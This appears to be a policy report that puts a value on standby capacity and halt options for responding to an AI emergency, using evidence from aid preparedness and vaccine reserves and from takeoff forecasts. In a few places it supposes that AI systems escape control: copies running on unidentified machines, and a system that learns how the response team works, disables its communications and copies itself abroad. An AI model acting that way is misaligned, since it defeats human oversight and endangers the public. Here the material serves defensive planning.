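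Spending to make a measure less harmful can therefore be as useful as spending to make it faster. Cutting the exercise cost from $1.5 billion to $0.5 billion adds $280 million to the staged plan's value, not counting any benefit from reduced hesitation. Backup generators and narrower legal powers could both lower that cost.

Unprepared governments may fail to act, but Winter and Bullock warn that they might also regulate clumsily and too harshly once the danger is obvious. The June 2026 export controls, which cut off every user of two Anthropic models, are a small example. If waiting leads to a blunt response like this, the damage it does counts against waiting, but the simple model leaves it out.

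### An option to halt AI development

Some of the largest proposals for AI safety are real options. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls for an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that the world would need to stop dangerous AI development on demand. It distinguishes this from the "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that would last until researchers could justify confidence that development was safe.

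Building the Off Switch now would give governments the option of a Halt later. Barnett and Scher want an eventual Halt, but they argue that people who don't should still agree that humanity ought to be able to stop. They add that the same ability to monitor AI development would help against terrorism and other threats. If so, the Off Switch would justify part of its cost even if nobody ever used it to halt development.

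Halting AI development would not contain a system that has already escaped, because a ban on new training runs would not switch off copies running on unidentified machines. But an Off Switch requires governments to know where powerful AI chips are, and an emergency team would need the same information to find those copies. A government should count only this knowledge of chip locations as a faster response, and value the rest of the Off Switch as prevention or delay.

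The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which employees of the leading AI companies published on July 28, 2026, makes a similar but milder request (full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, on the blog thezvi). The letter warns that AI companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that society "may need the option to buy time". It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but does not ask anyone to slow down now.

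The list of signatories saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 entries, nearly a quarter of them anonymous and almost half from Anthropic. A week later, US congressman Gottheimer (2026) put the number above 1,300 in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Only about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI division had signed by the first evening, so the letter is weak evidence of what most employees think. But Fortune (2026) noted that the signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, who would be among the people carrying out any slowdown.

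The signatories disagree about how likely they are to need the option. Dean Ball of OpenAI doesn't know whether or when slowing down will be necessary, but considers it negligent to have no plan for doing so. Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, thinks people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive. In the example, someone who put the chance of need at 20% would stage the capacity, and someone who put it at 80% would build it all immediately. Both people in the example can sign the same letter because they prefer staging to waiting.

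A halt would have serious drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a treaty for a halt and lists them. A halt would give up beneficial AI capabilities, cost industry and financial markets money, end the American lead in AI, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. It would also create some openings for authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept these drawbacks because they consider a race to superintelligence worse. A president who thought the danger was much lower would hesitate to order a halt, so the Off Switch would be worth less.

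Anyone who stops alone loses the most. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly expect to need a slowdown, but that no single company can risk starting one. Countries have the same problem. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together, without enforcement elsewhere, they would probably gain a couple of years.

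An agreement therefore lets companies use the option faster and with less sacrifice. If every leading company stops at once, none loses its place to a rival, so each has less reason to hesitate. Some of the groundwork could require few resources. Geoff Penington, another signatory from OpenAI, mentions antitrust problems, since competition law may treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as collusion. Legislators could settle that question now, without deciding whether anyone should slow down.

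Other parts would take much longer to build. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval for those above 10²². To enforce this, intelligence agencies and police would have to find existing AI chips and track new ones. Any group of more than 16 leading chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. An emergency team can't set all this up in the weeks after a warning.

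This option also gets harder to build while governments wait. Scher and colleagues expect AI chips to spread and their supply chain to become less concentrated, which would make the search and the tracking harder. Algorithms are improving too, so developers can train a more capable model with the same number of calculations, and a limit written today may be too high in a few years. Governments that pay for an Off Switch should therefore expect to keep revising it. In the example, if a delay doubled the cost of building to $2 billion, waiting would be worth $0.24 billion instead of $0.36 billion, even with no change in *s*. For a halt, *s* would probably fall as well.

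Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that the letter's signatories would use the time well. They propose to use it for security measures and stronger oversight, but he argues that neither would hold back an AI system that was rapidly improving itself. If he is right, a short pause would have a high exercise cost and little benefit, and any option to buy time would be worth having only if it could support a much longer halt.

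Some politicians already want to build now. In September 2026, a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on the leading AI companies to immediately set up a jointly negotiated, externally verifiable pacing framework. The lawmakers wanted the companies to work together until progress on safety had overtaken the race for capabilities. They addressed the companies directly because they expected AI to advance faster than governments could act. Companies can probably agree more quickly than countries can, so their framework would have a shorter build time, but it would bind only the companies that joined.

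Unlike an option on a share, which its owner can always ignore, an Off Switch can do more harm than the price paid for it. A government that builds the means to find and control every large group of AI chips passes them on to its successors, who may use them to favour certain companies or watch their opponents. If such misuse would do $2 billion of harm and has a 5% chance of happening, it reduces the option's value by $100 million, as much as the staged plan cost. Legislators could reduce the risk by requiring several parties to approve a halt, though each additional approval would slow the response.

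## What preparation has cost and saved in other emergencies

The figures for the package, $100 million and ten days saved, are invented because nobody has yet bought such a package for AI and measured the result. But aid agencies and health authorities have paid for standby capacity for years, and some have estimated how much time and money it saved.

### What aid agencies spent and how many days they gained

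In 2014, UNICEF and the World Food Programme spent $5.6 million on 49 preparedness measures in Chad, Pakistan and Madagascar. BCG, a consulting firm they hired to study the results, expected the measures to save $12 million in later emergencies, or about $2 for every dollar spent. It also expected them to speed up the response by about ten days on average.

One of the best investments was rebuilding an airstrip at Tissi in Chad, where rain closes the roads for about five months a year. The work cost $680,000 and let aid planes replace helicopters, a change BCG expected to save $5.2 million over ten years. A three-day course in Madagascar for 21 communications staff cost $19,700, and BCG expected it to save $59,300 and four days in an emergency.

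Two more UN agencies joined for a second study, WFP's *Return on Investment in Emergency Preparedness* (2017), with analysis by another consulting firm, PwC. It covered 84 measures and found an average gain of 14 days. The average saving was $2.60 per dollar spent, but the median was only $1.48 because a few measures had very high returns. The 84 measures included those from the first study, so the two results are not independent.

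The latest study, *Updated Return on Investment for Preparedness to Respond study* (Meyer, Calo and Sen, 2026), examined 19 of WFP's preparedness activities. It found savings of $3.40 per dollar and 25 days per emergency, and presents both figures as improvements on 2017. But most of the single-country activities did less well than this. With the weights in WFP's annex to the study (2026), the single-country activities together returned about $2.60 per dollar, the same as the 2017 average. The other 80 cents comes from two worldwide projects of a kind that the earlier studies left out: an app that lets people register themselves for aid and an online course for emergency staff.

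The 25-day average also covers a wide range of results. Four of the six groups of country-level activities saved between 5 and 14 days. Storing food near likely disaster areas saved 65 days, and sending out aid before a forecast disaster saved 59.

### How they estimated what would have happened otherwise

The same emergency can't be repeated under different conditions, so each study compared a response with a hypothetical one. UNICEF and WFP's *Return on Investment for Emergency Preparedness Study* listed the emergencies likely over ten years and estimated how each response would have gone without the preparedness measure. It used historical records where they existed and specialists' estimates otherwise. Meyer and colleagues (2026) relied on expert judgement to choose the comparison for each case and used cost data from WFP's country offices.

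The agencies were therefore helping to assess their own spending and hoped to use the results to persuade donors. This is a reason to treat the estimates as optimistic, though it doesn't make them wrong.

These estimates can depend heavily on a single assumption. The 2017 study credits mobile storage units kept in Yangon, Myanmar, with saving 42 days. But WFP expected that in a large emergency it could fly such units into the country within ten days, so the 42-day figure makes sense only for a smaller emergency that would not justify an airlift. For the online course, WFP calculated a return of $10 per dollar by assuming that training cuts response spending by 17%, a figure based on general research into staff training rather than on any particular emergency.

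Meyer and colleagues started with 60 activities and kept those with good enough data and a realistic comparison. Their method can generally calculate cost savings only for measures that responders used in an emergency, so it tends to leave out capacity that nobody ever used. Most standby capacity for AI may also go unused.

The time saved by different measures also overlaps. Malawi had several measures in place when Cyclone Freddy struck in 2023. WFP credits a staging area with saving 4 to 9 days, food stored in advance with 10 to 15, a list of pre-approved staff with 26, and a simulation exercise with 2 to 4. The sum is 42 to 54 days, but WFP estimated that even without the exercise, agencies would have reached the affected regions by road in 5 to 7 days. Some of the steps ran at the same time, as they could in an AI emergency, so a government can't find the total time saved by adding up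 the savings from each measure.

The dollar returns count only what agencies save on the response itself, such as cheaper transport and less spoiled food. A return of $3.40 therefore excludes the benefit to people who get food earlier because agencies respond 25 days sooner. For AI, by contrast, a faster response might save little on the response budget, and almost all its value would probably come from the time gained.

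The 2017 study weighed time savings without assigning them a monetary value, by multiplying the days saved by the number of people who benefited. In Uganda, UNICEF signed agreements with partner organizations before any emergency. One agreement saved 15 days for about 253,000 people, or 3.8 million person-days.

### The staging areas in Nepal

The World Food Programme's (WFP) work in Nepal is a complete example of such a calculation. In 2014, WFP opened its first staging area in the country, a site at Kathmandu's airport where responders receive relief goods, store them and load them onto trucks. It had mobile storage units, generators and forklifts. By 2024, WFP had set up 12 staging areas across all seven provinces, and it has handed ten of them over to the government.

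Responders used the network after an earthquake in 2024. To estimate the savings, WFP compared what the response cost with what it would have cost using improvised logistics and outside storage. It scaled the difference to the size of an average severe disaster in Nepal, multiplied it by how often such disasters happen, and discounted future savings. The benefits came to $9.4 million and the costs to $8.2 million, a net gain of $1.2 million. WFP also estimated that the network saves 7 to 14 days each time responders use it, because supplies clear customs and reach people sooner.

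If the true savings were 13% lower than estimated, the network would cost more than it saved. The estimate also depends on which past disasters count as severe. WFP normally counts a disaster as severe only if it affects a certain share of the population, between 2% and 6% depending on how many people already lack food. The earthquake fell below Nepal's threshold, so WFP lowered the threshold to match it. A lower threshold brings more past disasters into the count, and each one adds to the estimated benefit.

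The network could still be worth having for the time it saves. Suppose it saved half as much money as WFP estimates, leaving a net cost of $3.5 million, and responders used it five times. They would gain 35 to 70 days in total, at $50,000 to $100,000 per day. The five uses are illustrative, since WFP doesn't give a number.

### Standby vaccine plants

A plant reserved for pandemic vaccines is more like standby capacity for AI than a relief warehouse is, because it might go unused for decades, while relief workers use their warehouses every few years. After Covid-19 was detected, it took about two years to produce enough vaccine for 70% of the world's population. Most of that time was spent expanding production rather than discovering or approving vaccines. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) propose spending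 $60 billion at first and $5 billion a year afterwards so that the world could vaccinate 70% of people within six months in the next pandemic.

Their model has much the same parts as the formula for the AI package, but far better data. They estimate the chance of a pandemic from a record of 476 epidemics since 1600. The full record shows how much rarer large epidemics are than small ones, and the last 20 years show how often epidemics of any size begin. Together, these imply a yearly chance of about 1% for a pandemic at least as severe as Covid-19.

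Glennerster and colleagues put the expected loss from pandemics at $712 billion a year, counting deaths, lost output and lost schooling. Deaths account for nearly three-quarters of it. The researchers value a life at $1.3 million, a global estimate, and assume that no future pandemic will be deadlier than the highest credible estimate for the 1918 flu.

They also allow for building the wrong kind of vaccine plant. Nobody knows which technology will work against the next virus, so the plan funds both mRNA vaccines and older types. They estimate an 80% chance that at least one will succeed. If a technology succeeds, 30% of its plants can start production immediately, another 40% can switch over within two to six months, and the remaining 30% are useless. Even a successful campaign prevents only half of the harm, because treatments may already have reduced it and some people will refuse the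 vaccine.

The alternative to standby plants is for governments to build as many plants as they can once a pandemic begins, but shortages of parts and materials would limit construction. The table compares the two plans through the end of the next major pandemic, in billions of dollars at present value.

| | With standby plants | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, after income from renting out plants | 50 | 15 | 35 |
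| Harm prevented | 785 | 246 | 539 |
| Net benefit | 735 | 231 | 504 |

The standby plan reduces harm by finishing the vaccination campaign about seven months sooner. It also saves $32 billion in spending during the pandemic, when building in a hurry is expensive.

Glennerster and colleagues changed their inputs one at a time until the standby plants became the worse choice. Pandemics would have to be a twentieth as likely as they assumed, or the share of plants that can start immediately would have to fall from 30% to 1.2%. The AI package has a much smaller margin for error, because it stops being worthwhile if the yearly chance of an emergency falls from 0.1% to 0.063%.

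Forecasters disagree about pandemics even with four centuries of data. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, a later chapter by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, cites another forecast in which pandemics as severe as Covid-19 are at least twice as common. That difference hardly matters when the margin is a factor of 20, but estimates of AI risk can differ by a factor of 100.

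The chapter also cites a finding that a 70% effective Covid-19 vaccine would have been worth as much as a 95% effective one that arrived two months later. Responders to an AI emergency might face a similar choice between a quick, partial shutdown and a slower, more thorough one. In the baseline example, the window is still open after 20 days in 39% of emergencies and after 30 days in 35%. Using a quicker method on day 20 is therefore better than using a slower one on day 30, as long as the quicker method is at least 90% as likely to work as the slower one. If the slower method works half the time, the quicker one must work at least 45% of the time.

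### What a week was worth in Covid-19

Hallett found that locking down a week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England's first wave, or roughly 3,300 for each day of delay. At $1.3 million per life, acting a day earlier was worth about $4.3 billion. At the US government's value of $14.2 million, it was worth about $47 billion. Neither figure accounts for the cost of an extra week of lockdown.

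The estimate is less certain than the summary of Hallett's report suggested when it claimed that modelling had "established" the reduction. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* questioned this claim and traced the 48% to evidence from Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London and an academic paper. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah (2026) accepted on the inquiry's behalf that the word was too definitive. He also noted that the academic paper didn't make clear that it had accounted for people's voluntary precautions in the week before the lockdown, but maintained that the overall finding stood.

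Other critics reject the number entirely. An opinion piece in UnHerd (2025) cites a review of many studies in which lockdowns reduced Covid-19 deaths by only about 3% on average. That is evidence against very large effects, but the review measures the average effect of lockdowns, not how many deaths a week's delay causes while infections are growing quickly. If locking down a week earlier had cut first-wave deaths by 3% instead of 48%, it would have saved about 1,400 lives, or 200 for each day of that week.

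The government lost that week because it underestimated the threat, not because it was waiting for equipment. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), all four of the UK's governments underestimated it, and misleading assurances from the health department and a widespread belief that the country was well prepared made the problem worse. Standby capacity that exists mainly on paper can therefore slow a response, because officials who trust it feel less need to hurry.

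### What it costs to keep capacity in reserve

The European Union pays vaccine makers to keep production lines ready under a scheme called EU FAB. The European Commission (2022) set the price at €160 million a year for up to eight years. In return, the EU gets priority access to that production capacity in a health emergency. The companies still own the plants and use them for ordinary work at other times.

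HaDEA (2023), the EU agency that signed the contracts, reported that four contractors had agreed to reserve capacity for 325 million doses a year. That is enough to give two doses each to about 160 million people, roughly a third of the EU's population. If the EU pays the full budget, each reserved dose costs about €0.49 a year. For that fee, the companies must also keep their facilities up to date and monitor their supply chains, stockpiling materials where necessary, according to Zawya's *EU secures vaccine deals with Pfizer and others for future pandemic*.

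The standby plants that Glennerster and colleagues propose would cost about $2.50 per unit of yearly capacity to build and about $0.21 per unit each year to maintain. The EU pays more each year but doesn't have to build anything. Germany made a similar choice in 2022, when it contracted with five manufacturers to keep production ready. An AI emergency team could likewise pay a security firm or data-centre operator a yearly fee for priority instead of keeping its own staff on standby.

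The fee pays for faster mobilization, but it doesn't speed up the decisions that come first. In an emergency, EU officials would still have to select a vaccine, sign a supply contract and decide to activate the network before asking a plant to start. An AI team with a firm on retainer could also have to wait for decisions before the firm starts work.

### When standby capacity fails

The United States also paid for reserve vaccine capacity before Covid-19, and some of it failed. Glennerster and colleagues give the example of Emergent BioSolutions, which couldn't fulfil its reserve contracts to supply Johnson & Johnson's vaccine because of cross-contamination. An Ars Technica article they cite reports payments of $27 million a month to prepare the plant and 15 million ruined doses. According to its headline, the company had failed inspections beforehand, so the weakness was visible before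 the emergency.

Stored equipment can fail in ways that an inventory would not show. When American hospitals ran short of ventilators in spring 2020, about 2,000 of those in the national stockpile were unusable because a maintenance contract had lapsed the year before.

These cases show that the 80% availability assumed for the AI package needs testing. We can't calculate a failure rate from them, because nobody has published a list of all the standby capacity that governments called on and how much of it worked. With the other inputs unchanged, the package is worth about $199 million a year if it always works and $100 million if it works half the time. It costs $100 million, so it has to work at least half the time to be worth buying.

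Glennerster and colleagues recommend allowing and even encouraging companies to use their reserve plants to make other vaccines, because regular production would reveal faults. A standby team for AI emergencies could similarly work on ordinary hacking incidents. It would then discover expired passwords and missing staff before an emergency, although it might be short of people if two emergencies happened at once.

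Paying for several different kinds of capacity also helps. The later chapter on vaccines gives an example with six candidates, each with a 22% or 29% chance of success. A government that backs the four with the best individual chances has a 63% chance that at least one will work. Replacing one of them with a weaker candidate that uses a different technology raises this to 66%, because vaccines of the same type tend to fail together. In an AI emergency, a second team that relied on the same network and data-centre contacts as the first might fail along with it, so a less capable team with separate communications could be a better use of the money.

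### The cost of each day saved

Where a study gives both a cost and a number of days, dividing one by the other gives a rough price per day.

| Measure | Cost | Days saved | Cost per day saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications course in Madagascar | $19,700 | 4 per emergency | $4,900, if used once |
| Staging areas in Nepal | $8.2 million | 7 to 14 per use | $120,000 to $230,000, if used five times |
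| Standby vaccine plants | $35 billion | About 210 in the next major pandemic | About $165 million |
| Example AI package | $100 million a year | 10 per emergency | $10 billion, at a 0.1% yearly chance |

The first two rows leave out any savings on the response itself. The vaccine figure already subtracts rental income and savings during the pandemic. EU FAB is missing because the EU hasn't published how many days it expects to save.

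The AI package looks so expensive because the government would pay for it for an average of a thousand years per emergency. With the illustrative inputs, it still returns more than it costs. Each day it saves in an emergency is worth about $16 billion, or $1.60 for every dollar spent, while the vaccine plants return about $15 per dollar.

### What carries over to AI

Aid agencies saved much of their time by doing ordinary administrative work, such as approving staff, signing agreements and moving supplies, before an emergency instead of during it. An AI emergency team would have to do much of the same work, so this evidence applies fairly well. Percentages are more useful here than days because equal percentage cuts in response time are worth the same under the log-uniform distribution. The figures below come from the 2017 and 2026 studies.

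| Measure | Time without it | Time with it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired road, South Sudan | 2.5 months | 1.5 months | 40% |
| Simulation exercise, Malawi | 5 to 7 days | 3 days | 40% to 57% |
| Agreement with a partner, Uganda | 20 days | 5 days | 75% |
| Trained emergency staff, Uganda | At least 6 weeks | 1 to 3 days | More than 90% |

Cutting an AI response from 30 days to 20, a reduction of a third, looks modest by comparison, but some of these measures shorten only one step of a response. Mobilization takes five of the 30 days in the example, so cutting it by 90% would save only four and a half days. Agencies also started from slow procedures, such as six-week recruitment, that an AI company would probably abandon in an emergency.

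The aid agencies' largest savings are harder for an AI developer to copy. In Bangladesh in 2024, WFP sent cash to 89,560 households before forecast floods reached them, 88 days sooner than it would have under its usual procedure. This was possible because it had agreed beforehand which flood forecasts would trigger payment. An AI developer could also agree on triggers beforehand, but it has no long record of past emergencies to show which warning signs are reliable.

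The same lack of history makes it hard to apply the financial returns from disaster preparation to AI. WFP estimates how often severe disasters strike from 25 years of records, and it expects to use a warehouse repeatedly. A country that has several floods a decade can recover the cost from cheaper transport alone, but a government might use its standby capacity for AI only once, or never.

Finally, an AI system that resists control might plan around the emergency response, which cyclones and earthquakes can't do. It might learn how the standby team works and disable its communications first, or copy itself to countries where the team has no agreements. Drills against a cooperative test system could then show 80% availability when the real figure was 40%. At 40%, the package would be worth only about $80 million a year, less than it costs. A government could get a more realistic figure by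 having skilled attackers try to stop the team during its exercises.

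## Takeoffs lasting weeks and takeoffs lasting years

The estimate that cutting an emergency response from 30 days to 20 is worth $159 million a year assumes that the window for responding could last anywhere from one hour to three years. Only 4% of these windows close between day 20 and day 30. A government that knew how fast takeoff would be could narrow that range, and the same ten-day reduction might then be worth several times as much or nothing.

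Nobody knows how fast AI takeoff will be, but new evidence in November 2026 led several forecasters to expect it much sooner than before.

### Current forecasts

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. A small team from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed internal data on models, computing and staffing, along with staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

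The estimate is rough, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check it properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

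Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, treated METR's estimate as their most important evidence. They calculated that AI alone was making progress happen 1.7 times as fast as it had historically. They then used several methods to forecast when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.

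| Method | When AI could replace human AI researchers |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Run the group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

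All of them now expect this to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They see a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their views changed quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had reported dates only slightly earlier than before. At the time, Kokotajlo, who expected the earliest dates, gave a 50% chance that AI would replace human AI researchers before 2029. Even under his version of the model, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was less than 4%.

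Other forecasters reached similar conclusions. *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic, 2026) puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz is a little more cautious, and puts the chance that AI replaces human AI researchers in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Most of these forecasts rely heavily on the same METR study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

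There are also reasons to expect slower change. Although the abilities AI research depends on are improving rapidly in METR's own tests of public models (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*), models do much worse at work that needs judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

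How much a faster response matters depends on how quickly AI's research judgement improves. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the AI Futures Project's model by splitting this judgement into two skills. One is knowing which small experiments will still work at full scale, which a company can check and train for. The other is knowing whether better test scores mean a more useful model, which is much harder to check. If AI improves at both equally fast, the model predicts AI that can automate all white-collar work in June 2027. If it improves at the harder skill only a sixth as fast, the date moves back 20 months, to February 2029. There is little data on how fast AI improves at one skill relative to the other.

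### Why a forecast of takeoff is not a forecast of the window

Most of these forecasts are about when takeoff will start. A government also needs to know how long it will last, and an early takeoff could still be slow.

In February, before METR's findings, Cotra (2026) suggested in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* that people who worry little about AI often expect human-level AI soon but think it will change the physical world very slowly. Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by progress in physical technology such as batteries, materials and robots. On the fast view, AI improves itself for some months with little visible effect, then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months, weeks or days. On the slow view, the same change takes years because AI also has to automate factories and chip production before progress can accelerate itself. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect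 no takeoff at all.

An older analysis, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, is one of the few to estimate the odds of different durations. Assuming that training human-level AI takes relatively little computing, it gives about a 40% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year, 70% that it lasts less than three years and 90% that it lasts less than ten. It measures takeoff from an early point, when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks. This report's definition is closer to the later stretch from human-level AI to superintelligence, for which the analysis gives a best guess of less than a year unless people choose to go slower.

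Even a reliable forecast of how long takeoff will last wouldn't give the length of the window. In the invented timeline, takeoff lasted a year, but the window lasted only 24 days because the warning came late. The window can also be longer than takeoff if a usable warning arrives before takeoff begins.

Slow physical change would lengthen the window only if an AI system needs new factories or robots to take control. If it can take control through existing computers, or by persuading and paying people, the window could close before the physical world has changed much. The cases below are therefore defined by how long the window lasts. A takeoff of several weeks will probably leave a window of weeks at most, while a takeoff of several years could leave a window of almost any length.

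### If the window lasts weeks

Suppose that every window lasts between 7 and 60 days, with the same probability for every doubling, and that the other inputs are the same as in the baseline example. A change that rescued every response would still be worth $4 billion a year. The chance that the window closes during the days saved is now:

P(*R* − *d* < *W* ≤ *R*) = ln(*R* / (*R* − *d*)) / ln(60 / 7)

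For a cut from 30 days to 20, this is 0.405 / 2.148, or about 19%, which makes the package worth $755 million a year. The 30-day response would arrive in time in about 32% of emergencies and the 20-day response in about 51%. To cover its $100 million cost, the package still needs a 2.5% chance of making the difference:

*d* = 30 × (1 − e^(−0.025 × 2.148)) ≈ 1.6 days

A measure that saved two days would be worthwhile here, though it would not have been in the baseline, where the break-even was 6.7 days.

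The shape of the distribution matters much less when the range is this narrow. If every length from 7 to 60 days is equally likely, the package is still worth about $755 million and the break-even is 1.3 days. In the baseline, the same change cut the package's value by three-quarters.

The starting point matters a great deal, however.

| Ten days saved | Value per year |
|---|---|
| From 70 days to 60 | Nothing |
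| From 60 days to 50 | $339 million |
| From 30 days to 20 | $755 million |
| From 17 days to 7 | $1.65 billion |
| Any further saving below 7 days | Nothing |

A government that needs 90 days to respond would gain nothing until it cut its response time by more than 30 days. One that can already respond within a week has no reason to pay for more speed unless it thinks some windows are shorter than a week.

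Measures that shorten ordinary administrative steps suit this case well. In the earlier breakdown of a 30-day response, authorization took 16 days, and legal powers agreed in advance could cut that to 6. Those powers alone would be worth the full $755 million, minus any harm they did. A standby team that saved four days of mobilization would be worth about $266 million if mobilization was holding up the response.

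### If the window lasts years

If every window instead lasts between one and five years, a 30-day response always arrives in time. The only benefit of cutting it to 20 days is any damage this prevents while the AI system is still loose. The government should then spend its $100 million on something else.

Some responses need a capacity that takes far longer than 30 days to create, such as a register of the world's AI chips or a secure facility for studying dangerous models. Suppose that stopping the AI system is impossible without a capacity of this kind, that building it takes 18 months, or 540 days, and that the government starts only when the warning arrives. It would finish in time in about 76% of emergencies. A measure costing $100 million a year that speeds up the work would break even at:

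*d* = 540 × (1 − e^(−0.025 × ln 5)) ≈ 21 days

A government could plausibly save three weeks on an 18-month project by choosing a site, drafting the legislation or agreeing the contracts before the warning. If the window is equally likely to be any length from one to five years, the break-even rises to about 37 days, which still seems achievable.

Cutting the build time to one year would save 175 days and be worth about $973 million annually. Cutting it further would add nothing, because no window in this case is shorter than a year. Staged building therefore suits long windows far better than windows of a few weeks.

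### When nobody knows which case applies

A government has to choose its measures before it knows how long the window will last. Suppose, for illustration, that it sees a 30% chance of the window lasting hours, a 40% chance of 7 to 60 days, and a 30% chance of one to five years.

Cutting the response from 30 days to 20 is then worth 40% of $755 million, or about $302 million a year. All of this value comes from windows that last weeks, because a 20-day response is still too slow when the window lasts hours and a 30-day response is already fast enough when it lasts years. The package breaks even at about 3.8 days.

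The $302 million is nearly double the baseline value because the weights give windows of 7 to 60 days a 40% chance, compared with 21% in the baseline distribution. Even if 40% is too high, the package covers its cost as long as that chance is at least 13%.

The table shows what happens to the package, and to faster completion of the 18-month project, as the forecast changes.

| Chance of hours / weeks / years | Cutting a response from 30 days to 20 | Cutting a build time from 540 days to 365 |
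|---|---|---|
| 30% / 40% / 30% | $302 million | $292 million |
| 45% / 45% / 10% (faster) | $340 million | $97 million |
| 70% / 20% / 10% (much faster) | $151 million | $97 million |
| 10% / 30% / 60% (slower) | $226 million | $584 million |

In every row, the package is worth more than the $100 million it costs. The value of a shorter build time varies sixfold, so the government should review that spending whenever forecasts change.

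These figures assume that the government starts the 18-month project only after the warning. If it had already finished the project and could use the new capacity within 30 days, the capacity would also help in windows lasting weeks. With the 30/40/30 weights, and still assuming that no response works without the capacity, having it ready would be worth about $808 million a year, nearly two-thirds of it from windows lasting weeks. A government that expects a fast takeoff therefore has a strong reason to finish long projects beforehand, if it still has time.

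### What a new forecast should change

Forecasts of when takeoff starts and how long it lasts should affect spending differently. A new forecast of the duration changes how long the government is likely to have to respond, and so which kinds of measures are worth buying. A new forecast of the start date changes how likely an emergency is in each of the next few years, and whether the government can expect to build a capacity in time.

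In the baseline example, a chance of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years. Suppose new evidence convinces officials that the whole 1% falls within the next two years. The yearly chance is then 0.5%, and with the 30/40/30 weights the package is worth about $1.5 billion in each of those years. The government could get the same total benefit by buying the package for two years instead of ten, paying $200 million rather than $1 billion. But it would need the team and the legal powers almost immediately.

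The start date matters even more for slow projects. If the government began the 540-day project at the start of December 2026, it would finish in late May 2028. That would be too late if AI replaces human AI researchers in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, and a serious emergency follows within months. But it would be nine months before ronbodkin's later date for the automation of white-collar work. A government that found both forecasts credible might start the project anyway, but it should also pay for simpler measures it can have ready within weeks, such as an on-call list and a signed agreement with a data-centre operator.

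Waiting for a clearer forecast is also risky. Kokotajlo's expected date moved about a year earlier in less than three months, so a government that had planned to start an 18-month project two years before takeoff could have found that it no longer had time to finish. It is safer to postpone only what the government can build quickly, and to start slow projects while the date still looks far away. If the forecast moves later, letting a yearly contract lapse costs the government less than abandoning a half-built facility.

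Mowshowitz warns against plans that need more time than a 2027 takeoff would allow, and against plans that fail if the crucial events come later. That is a reason to divide an emergency budget among windows of different lengths. A RAND paper described by Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473* gives similar advice on national strategy. Because so much about the coming takeoff is unknown, it recommends that the United States spend money now on keeping its options open, including on plans for responding to crises.

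### Buying time by slowing AI development

Governments and companies can also try to gain time by slowing AI development. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next model by six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei suggested that the law should require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first.

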